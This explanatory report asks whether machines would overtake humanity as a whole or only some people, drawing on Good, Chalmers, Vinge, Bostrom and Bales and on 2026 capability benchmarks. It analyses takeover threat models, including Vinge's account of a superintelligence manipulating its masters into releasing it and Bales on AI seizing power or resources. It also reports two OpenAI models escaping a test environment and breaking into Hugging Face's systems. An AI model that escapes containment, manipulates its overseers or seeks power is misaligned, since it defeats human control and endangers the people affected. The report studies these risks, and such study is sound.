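# Would machines overtake all of humanity or only some people? Collective and individual singularity

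## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines are more intelligent than humans, and humans can no longer predict or control change. People differ greatly in ability and power, though discussions of the singularity tend to treat humanity as a single group. AI could conceivably leave most people behind while a few keep pace, grow rich or hold power. Anyone who asks whether machines will overtake humans therefore also has to ask which humans they would overtake.

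### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). It opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. Such a machine would greatly outdo "any man however clever" in every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The term now covers any rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

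The philosopher David Chalmers later took the argument apart to see what it rests on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person stands above a mouse. His argument then runs:

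1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++, unless a disaster, a ban or plain lack of interest stops people or machines from using their ability to build it.

Good's reasoning depends on its third step. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design something better than the best machine humans can design. Humans designed this machine, so it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

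Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines also get faster. Suppose a machine needs two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The successor does the same job in one year, and the next machine does it in six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. In theory, an infinite number of generations fits into four years, each 10 percent more intelligent than the last. Chalmers grants that physical limits would end the series at some point, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

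Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create "entities with greater than human intelligence" and that progress would then run much faster because those entities would drive it. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals can often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would surpass humans by a comparable margin. He called this the singularity because it would be a point where people's existing models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules". Good had expected his machine within the twentieth century, while Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human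 intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought computers were only one route to superhuman intelligence. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Some of these routes would lift particular people above the rest, and one of his reviewers warned that this "creates a rather sinister elite".

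### One clever man, or everyone

Good compares the machine with any one man, however clever, but concludes that it would leave behind the intelligence of man in general, which is a different standard. No single person designs a modern computer chip along with the factory that makes it, so a machine could outthink the best chip designer alive and still do worse than the industry that employs that designer. Chalmers faces the same difficulty because he measures AI+ against the most intelligent human, although many humans working together would have built it.

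Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a related objection from the writer Ramez Naam. Naam argues that groups of people working together with their tools are already greater-than-human intelligences, and that they advance science and technology in ways unaided individuals cannot. If a large laboratory is already more intelligent than any individual human, and no laboratory has yet set off a runaway, then a machine that outperforms one researcher need not set one off either.

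Good's reasoning suggests a partial answer, because the explosion itself would close the gap between passing the cleverest person and passing everybody together. If a machine that surpasses each individual soon builds much better machines, the gap might last only weeks, and the distinction would hardly matter. If each improvement is slow or expensive, the gap might last years, during which AI would be more capable than any person but less capable than humanity as a whole. How much the distinction matters therefore depends a good deal on the speed of the explosion, which Good did not estimate.

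Other writers compare AI with humanity as a whole from the start. The futurist Ray Kurzweil took up Vinge's term in a 2005 bestseller. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, summarises Kurzweil's version as the moment when AI exceeds humanity's collective intelligence, and adds that people would also merge with the machines. Kahn reads Vinge the same way, but Vinge's essay refers to "greater than human intelligence" without specifying how many humans he means.

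Later terms are loose in the same way. Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, but authors differ on whether "human" means one person or all people together. Chalmers clearly means one person. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That standard is about effects, so AI could meet it without out-thinking anyone in particular. Demis Hassabis, who leads the research company Google DeepMind, made a claim that was also about effects at Stanford in June 2026. He said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

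### Three questions under one name

"Collective singularity" and "individual singularity" have no standard definitions. In this report, a collective singularity is a transition in which machines overtake humanity as a whole, and an individual singularity is one in which they overtake some people while others keep pace, gain or stay in control. Even with these definitions, "overtake" combines three questions.

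- Who is outperformed? This is about ability: whose work, reasoning or invention AI can better.
- Who gains? This is about money, health and the other good things that advanced AI might bring.
- Who loses control? This is about who can decide what the machines do, and who can stop them.

An answer to one of these does not settle the others, as a few imagined cases show.

| Case | Who is outperformed | Who gains | Who loses control |
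|---|---|---|---|
| AI betters everyone; a few people own and command it | Everyone, owners included | The owners | Everyone except the owners |
| AI betters everyone; elected governments direct it and share the proceeds | Everyone | Nearly everyone | No one |
| AI betters everyone and seizes power | Everyone | Perhaps no one | Everyone |
| AI betters everyone, enriches them and bit by bit takes over their decisions | Everyone | Everyone, at least for a time | Everyone |
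| AI betters most workers; leading experts use it to do more | Most people | The experts and the owners | No one, at least at first |

A simple contest between humans and machines leaves out the case in which a few people own and command the AI. The singularity is then collective in ability, since the owners can't match the machine either, but individual in gains and control. People can own and command a machine that outperforms them, just as shareholders can own an airline without knowing how to fly.

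Good and Vinge disagree about whether such owners could stay in command. Good allowed that the machine might be docile. Vinge replied that people could no more keep such a machine as their tool than rabbits could keep people as theirs. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led the masters to release them. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine would not help much, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the people who built the dangerous version. If Vinge is right, a few owners would command the machine only for a time, and after that no human would. His argument relies heavily on analogy, though, and a machine might not want to escape as a prisoner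 does.

Vinge also touched briefly on who gains. He wrote that as automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs, truly productive work becomes the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". On his account, the approach to the singularity divides people, and its arrival then ends "the human era" for everyone.

Control can divide people even if the machines obey. Researchers speak of "aligning" AI with human values. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints a remark in which Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, asked "aligned to whose values?" and what should happen if parts of humanity disagree. An AI that faithfully serves one group may be out of control from every other group's point of view.

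### The claims that it has begun

The question seems more pressing than it would have in 1993, because in 2026 several of the people who build AI said that the singularity was under way or close. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn. In May Hassabis ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated that ending beforehand, according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*. In July Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was saying only that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*,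 who also notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful statement in a speech at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, took the singularity to mean that AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up, and said 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had started. He could point to AI systems that now write software better and more efficiently than the vast majority of software engineers, and that let one person build what once took a team. In mathematics, they have supplied core insights behind solutions to long-standing problems, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Researchers have used them to design viruses from scratch and find candidate drugs, and the systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment on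 their own. Kahn adds that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by a single unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems.

These are large achievements, but it is hard to tell from them who is being overtaken. A model that settles a problem on which mathematicians had failed for decades has done something that no individual, and in a sense not even the whole profession, had managed. Yet the same system gives a lone programmer the output of a team, which looks like a gain for that programmer. The speakers are also not disinterested, since Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Clark all help run companies that sell AI.

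Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered Altman within days in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They hold that a singularity has two features, machines that repeatedly improve themselves and machines whose intelligence exceeds that of humans, and that current systems have neither. The numbers inside a language model, its "weights", stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from what it does. People must start another training run to improve it. Models help by writing code and generating training data, but always within a process that humans began.

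The point about fixed weights seems weaker than they make it. Good required only that a machine design a better one, not that it rewrite itself while running, and a model with fixed weights could do that by writing the code and running the experiments for its successor. The human role is harder to dismiss. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. It also reported that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. In December, Altman likewise described "full RSI" as a button that people had yet to push, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. By Good's standard, the explosion has not fully started, although AI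 does a growing part of the work that would lead to it.

Riemer and Peter also object that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks, they write, and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, a claim that AI has overtaken humans means little until someone specifies the tasks and the people. Gains and control do not depend on a single scale. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter see this as a failure of OpenAI's security, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence. They may well be right, but OpenAI did not control its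 models for part of that test.

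## What counts as overtaking one person, or all of humanity

Good starts with a machine that can outthink any one man and concludes that everyone would be left behind. These are different thresholds. AI crosses the individual threshold when it is more capable than any single human, and the collective threshold when it is more capable than all of humanity working together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used both an individual and a collective standard. In 1997 he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted on the discussion site LessWrong. This is an individual standard, but it requires the machine to surpass even the best individuals by a wide margin. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added a collective standard, which Katja Grace describes in *Superintelligence 6*, part of her reading guide to the book. On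 Bostrom's curve, machine intelligence first passes the human level, meaning that of an ordinary adult with modern tools. It then reaches "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Later a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilization, and after that comes "strong superintelligence".

How long AI would spend between the levels depends on how fast its intelligence grows. Bostrom sets that rate equal to the effort going into improving the system, divided by how hard it is to improve. After crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its ability. He therefore thought that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

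Grace doubts that one project would quickly come to contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does, and she gives Google as an example. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on web searches and Google makes searching 10 percent faster, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. Google's search engine already finds documents faster than any person could, but it barely speeds up its own development. AI that writes software and runs experiments does a far larger share of the work of building its successor, but the same arithmetic applies. An AI can be far past the individual threshold at some task and still be a long way from crossover.

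The collective threshold can also be applied to each ability separately. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same guide, lists abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy, social manipulation and technology research. Bostrom calls one of these a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of global civilization combined. An AI might have such a lead in hacking but not in persuading people.

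### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general domains, according to the EA Forum. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which would not work out calculus however much time they had.

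The definitions of speed and quality superintelligence compare the machine with one human mind, but the definition of collective superintelligence compares it with the best systems that exist now, including companies, states and whole scientific disciplines. Bostrom therefore does not count present-day humanity as a superintelligence, although he thought it came close by the standards of the Pleistocene.

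Adding people helps a company with some tasks more than others. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that companies can develop a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once because people can split those jobs into human-sized pieces. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would be unlikely to come up with general relativity, which Einstein did largely alone.

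Grace compares a faster mind with a larger group in *Superintelligence 5*. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. She suspects that a fast mind can do nearly everything a comparable group can, at least as well. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but she thinks one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

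AI could combine the three forms more easily than people can. Bostrom notes that digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons, and that their owners could copy them freely. He also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. So AI may not stay at the individual threshold for long, since ten thousand copies of a good engineer are more like an engineering firm than a single engineer. Still, like the average physicists, the copies may not help much with a problem that the original can't see how to solve.

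### Whether the individual is the right unit

Most tests of AI compare single models with single people. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) trace this to two kinds of individualism in how researchers define artificial general intelligence. Ontological individualism treats intelligence as a property of an individual person or system. Methodological individualism tests the individual alone, although most intelligent work happens among other people. They count Bostrom as one of the exceptions because he compares machines with humanity's combined intellectual capability as well as with one person.

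They object that researchers present the choice of unit as technical when it depends on values, though they don't call the individual the wrong unit. A machine built to rival one person would probably be a very different technology from one built to rival a society, with different effects on everybody else, and they leave open which would be better to build, if either. They also suggest that many of the unexpected harms from AI arose because developers tested it on isolated tasks and ignored the social setting in which people would use it.

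On their account, a group's intelligence includes identifying problems as well as solving them. They draw on the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who saw democracy as a way for people to find out together what their problems are and which goals are worth having. Anderson's example is community forestry in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the local forests, but many forestry groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had housework. The exclusion made the groups less efficient as well as less fair. If that is typical, humanity's collective ability depends on the institutions through which people work together, so there is no fixed level for AI to exceed.

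This makes it hard to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that Bostrom's yardstick seems difficult, if not impossible, to turn into a test. A formal definition doesn't solve the problem. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a Universal Intelligence Measure, which scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* explains that one could in principle score the average human, the smartest human or all humans together, and then look for AI that scores higher. But the measure is incomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly, and it gives no reason to choose one of those three scores over another. Researchers can test the individual standard, but nobody knows how to test the collective one, which matters more for the fate of humanity.

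An article in The Conversation from about 2013 argued that AI should have to compete with a "Global Brain", made up of all the world's people and everything they use to think and communicate, from writing to the internet. It concluded that a singularity is much further off by that standard. Counting tools is fair, since nobody would judge modern science by what scientists can do without books. But the article also counts AI as a tool, so every advance in AI strengthens the human side, and AI could never overtake humanity as long as all of it belonged to humanity. The comparison therefore requires deciding which AI systems are on the human side, and that depends on who controls them.

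### Three ways to add people up

Even with the tools settled, people's abilities can be combined in more than one way. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments that compare groups with individuals, and the groups mostly do better. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. The person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. In 2010 Woolley and colleagues found that a group's results across many tasks had more to do with how well its members coordinated than with their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member.

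AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than anyone who works in it. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the way individual abilities are added up. Suppose the hospital has ten doctors, two in each of five specialties, and a hundred patients arrive each day, twenty for each specialty. Each doctor can see ten patients a day, and correctly diagnoses 90 percent of patients in the doctor's own specialty and 40 percent of the others.

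- **Best member.** A doctor working alone sees a typical mix of patients, two from the specialty and eight from outside it. That gives 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.4 = 5 correct diagnoses a day.
- **Sum of members.** Ten doctors who each work like this make 10 × 5 = 50 correct diagnoses.
- **Coordinated output.** A receptionist sends every patient to the right specialist, and the same ten doctors make 100 × 0.9 = 90 correct diagnoses.

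Coordination can also go badly. If the doctors take patients as they come and spend half the day arguing about who should treat whom, they see only 50 patients and diagnose 25 correctly. Suppose two AI systems then see the same 100 patients. One diagnoses 70 correctly and the other 40, and each system is equally accurate across specialties.

| How to count the doctors | Correct diagnoses a day | Against the AI that gets 70 | Against the AI that gets 40 |
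|---|---|---|---|
| Best single doctor | 5 | AI ahead | AI ahead |
| Sum of ten doctors working separately | 50 | AI ahead | Doctors ahead |
| Ten doctors, well coordinated | 90 | Doctors ahead | Doctors ahead |
| Ten doctors, badly coordinated | 25 | AI ahead | AI ahead |

Whether the weaker AI has overtaken the doctors depends on whether they can agree on who sees which patient. The stronger AI is more accurate than every doctor over the whole day, at 70 percent compared with the 50 percent that a doctor manages on a typical mix of patients. Yet for every patient, two doctors in the building are more likely to be right than the AI is, and all the doctors are still useful.

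Which row matters depends on the task. For therapy, the sum is about right, because ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. For discovering general relativity, only the best member may count. The collective threshold refers to humanity "working together", which is the third row, and it assumes that something directs each problem to the people best able to solve it. Markets, scientific journals and governments do some of this, but no institution does all of it.

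### What humanity can muster, and how many AIs there are

Some writers on AI risk now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is far more intelligent than humanity as a whole, to distinguish it from moderate superintelligence, which outdoes each individual but not everyone together. They adopted the term partly because people had begun to use "superintelligence" for AI that was merely very good at coding or a few other tasks, and fighting over the word seemed hopeless. Their main reason is that they think the two kinds differ in danger. In their view, careful people could build the moderate kind and survive, but the overwhelming kind would probably kill everyone unless its makers got its goals almost exactly right.

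Critics of the term reply that AI need not be smarter than humanity to defeat it. In a real conflict, people would bring only the part of their ability that they could coordinate, and AI would have to beat only that part. If humanity musters a quarter of its strength, AI needs far less ability to win, much as the threshold drops from 90 to 25 in the hospital. The outcome also depends on what defences people have prepared, not just on the AI's intelligence. Some critics therefore prefer the term "takeover-capable AI". Others would add a category for AI that people can still control but that could build something uncontrollable if it obtained enough computing power, because such AI calls for different precautions, such as guarding the computers.

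These replies seem right. The collective threshold is a reasonable way to decide who is outperformed, but a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous, because AI could take control well before reaching it. And a system that outthinks humanity might be unable to take control if it has hardly any hardware or access to the outside world.

Counting the machines is as hard as counting the people. An "instance" of AI could be one running chain of reasoning, all copies of one program, everything a single company operates, or every system that pursues the same goal. The philosopher Bales (2024) likewise says in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and hence how to count them. The choice matters a great deal to arguments such as Holden Karnofsky's, in which very large numbers of copies make up for each AI having only human-level ability. A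 million copies might each be no more capable than a good employee, but counted as one system they may already be more capable than any company.

Copies of an AI system should probably count as one system if they can make and keep plans together, however many computers they run on. The most cautious test would then compare all machine intelligence with the part of human intelligence that people can coordinate. This is a worst case, because AI systems that belong to rival companies or countries might cooperate no better than their owners do. But it covers a danger that comparing one model with one person would miss. A large population of moderately superhuman systems, none of them threatening alone, could make itself very useful while gradually gaining more power for itself.

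### From ability to power

Greater ability does not automatically bring greater power, even among people. Intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks it conflates intelligence with power. Physicists do not run the world, and powerful people mostly owe their position to authority and trust, which get many others to work with them.

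Patel's best example compares Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, with Britain as a whole. Britain had a great many people like Trevithick, and their combined work helped it build a global empire. Most of the power from their abilities went to the society that could use them. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and finds this more plausible than a single AI outthinking the world.

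A reader replied that Patel's examples all concern humans, who rarely combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. An AI might have both. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could also cooperate without having to win each other's trust. This weakens Patel's argument, because trust is hard for humans to build largely because their interests conflict. The argument still has some force, since copies need electricity, chips and permission to act, and for now they get all of these from people.

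### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales asks what humans would lose if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. He distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do, from power to do things, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. He derives three kinds of disempowerment from these two meanings.

- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and it serves their careers, so the coach does not dominate them.
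- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a decent daily life: to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things that seem meaningful.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss, as a species, of its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Some philosophers think that merely being able to control people illegitimately is enough to dominate them. Bales thinks very powerful AI would almost trivially have that ability, so he focuses on whether the AI would use it.

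The three don't always occur together. An AI that grew rich and hired people to work for it would have power over them, but the jobs might leave them better able to live as they wished. Or humanity might keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems took over the rest of the Milky Way and built a civilisation across it. People would have no say in nearly everything that civilisation did, so Bales counts them as largely disenfranchised. Yet they could be flourishing on Earth, with nobody giving them orders. He admits that one could reasonably deny that this is disempowerment.

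### Why a dictator would not disenfranchise humanity

The most important case for an individual singularity is one person using obedient AI to rule everyone else. This ruler dominates nearly all of humanity. Whether people are also incapacitated depends on the ruler, who might keep them comfortable or let them starve. But humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. He lists "the dictatorial whims of a single human" among the kinds of human influence that disenfranchisement would rule out.

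Bales does not think such a dictatorship would be harmless. He says early on that a group of people might use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else, but he sets the case aside because his subject is AI systems that seize power themselves. His definition still treats humanity's influence much as the first row of the hospital table treats the doctors' skill, because one very influential human is enough for humanity to have influence. If we instead counted how many people have a say, the dictatorship and the AI takeover would look almost the same, because nearly everyone loses their say in both.

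There are reasons to keep Bales's distinction, even if it might make little practical difference to most of the ruler's subjects. He points out that people who care whether humanity survives now make many important decisions, and that this safeguard would be lost if AI without that concern took over. A dictator would usually want at least some humans to survive. Dictators also die, and people around them can sometimes sway them or their successors. How reassuring this is depends on how much a ruler with AI would still need other people, which also affects how likely coups are. But Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control to AI is different from a democracy losing it, and some of the dictator's subjects might welcome the change.

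### How strong the AI would have to be

Bales shows that the claim that humans must lose power if AI gains it confuses two meanings of power. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But the usual argument that AI will seek power concerns the power to do things, which comes from resources such as money and technology that help with almost any goal. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cured cancer would become rich, and patients would be better off too. The argument therefore needs further steps to show that humans would lose power, and Bales examines two ways of supplying them.

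One possibility Bales considers is that AI might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works only if AI falls in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control people but weak enough that their work is still useful to it or their resistance still dangerous. AI between the individual and collective thresholds could plausibly fall in this zone, since it could outwit any one person but everyone together could still be a danger to it. AI far beyond the collective threshold might have little reason to control people. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, because any AI able to control humans might already be too capable to need them.

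Even in that zone, force might not be the best method. Countries often get more from trade than from war, which is expensive and risky even for the winner. Humans attacked by one AI could fight back with other AI systems, or ally with some AIs against others. An AI that considered this might prefer paying people to forcing them. Economic pressure could still give it a hold over them, as critics say of some international lenders, but showing this would take a more complicated argument.

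The other route is taking resources. An AI with no interest in controlling people could still take so much land, energy and material for its own purposes that humans would be left without what they need to live. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the extreme version when he wrote that "you are made out of atoms" that the AI can use for something else. An AI could take this route however far its capability had passed the collective threshold.

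Whether AI would go that far depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system that aims only to advise on one trade within the next minute has no use for the world's resources, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, can always use more. If AI relentlessly pursued goals of the second kind, both incapacitation and disenfranchisement would be much more plausible. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI will develop such goals, although many systems with modest goals could also do serious damage together, as locusts do.

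Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. The case for them is relatively strong if AI becomes radically more capable than humans and pursues power without limit, but notably weaker if those assumptions fail. In April 2024 he called the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. At least one of the claims he lists looks less speculative now: that AI will be substantially more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks. AI's work in software and mathematics in 2026 has gone a long way towards establishing that claim. It is much weaker evidence about what goals AI will have, or whether force would serve those goals better than trade. Bales guessed that AI would not seek power insatiably, partly because he expected people to do something about the risk.

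## Tests of AI against individuals, teams and humanity's accumulated work

Comparing a model with one person is fairly easy, since both can do the same task. Comparing it with a team is harder, and testing all eight billion people is impossible, so there is less evidence for larger groups. For humanity as a whole, the best substitute is probably the set of problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

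### Against one person

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR introduced its "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The calculation assumes that success falls off smoothly as tasks get longer:

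P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as t increases. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of 27-hour tasks, 80 percent of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 20 percent of those that take 108 hours.

In 2025 the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 was around 110 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

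METR averages the human time for each task over the people who succeeded, so it describes a competent specialist who finishes the job and is a poor measure of the best specialist or of those who gave up. To see how much this matters, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time was much steadier, always changing by less than 10 percent.

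The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early progress on METR's chart required little improvement in ability, but the recent progress, from hours to days, is outside the range where difficulty barely changes.

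The harder objection is that real jobs are messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this case with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. It compares these with METR-style estimates of the length of task the same models can complete with 80 percent success. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in-house and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that the models could reliably do research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

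Naam converted each model's score on a general index of AI capability into METR's hours rather than using METR's direct measurements, and the conversion adds a source of error. He also considers the objection that some in-house tasks may have been impossible for anyone, whereas METR can check its tasks against people who finished them. But such errors probably can't explain all of a gap of 30 or 40 times, and other evidence points the same way. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its own capability index, on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can take over any job that would take a person 27 hours.

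### Against the best of several experts

METR compares AI with a typical successful specialist. A test from October 2026 comes close to a stricter comparison, with the best specialist available. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The test used eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts.

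The test was meant to measure judgment about experiments separately from programming skill. Each contestant, human or AI, could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best human attempt on each.

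Each contestant's score depended on how much computing it needed. If the best expert takes 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

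In the hospital example, this human side is more like the ten well-coordinated doctors than any one of them. The best expert for each problem was chosen after the results were known, which no real institution can do. Opus 5.5 still did better on average. The test leaves out cooperation, because experts on the same problem never worked together.

Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier, which reflects how fast they reach a good answer, has doubled about every 3 months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months. The experts were also better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

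Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Of the human submissions, 20 percent followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent altered a known part.

All eight problems came with a clear score, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and no expert attempted the harder version, so people might have done worse too.

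People have kept more of their lead over AI on tasks with no clear score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a test by Anthropic, experienced AI safety researchers compared 92 pairs of research proposals. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with their choices about 77 percent of the time. Its model Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such a test can only measure agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

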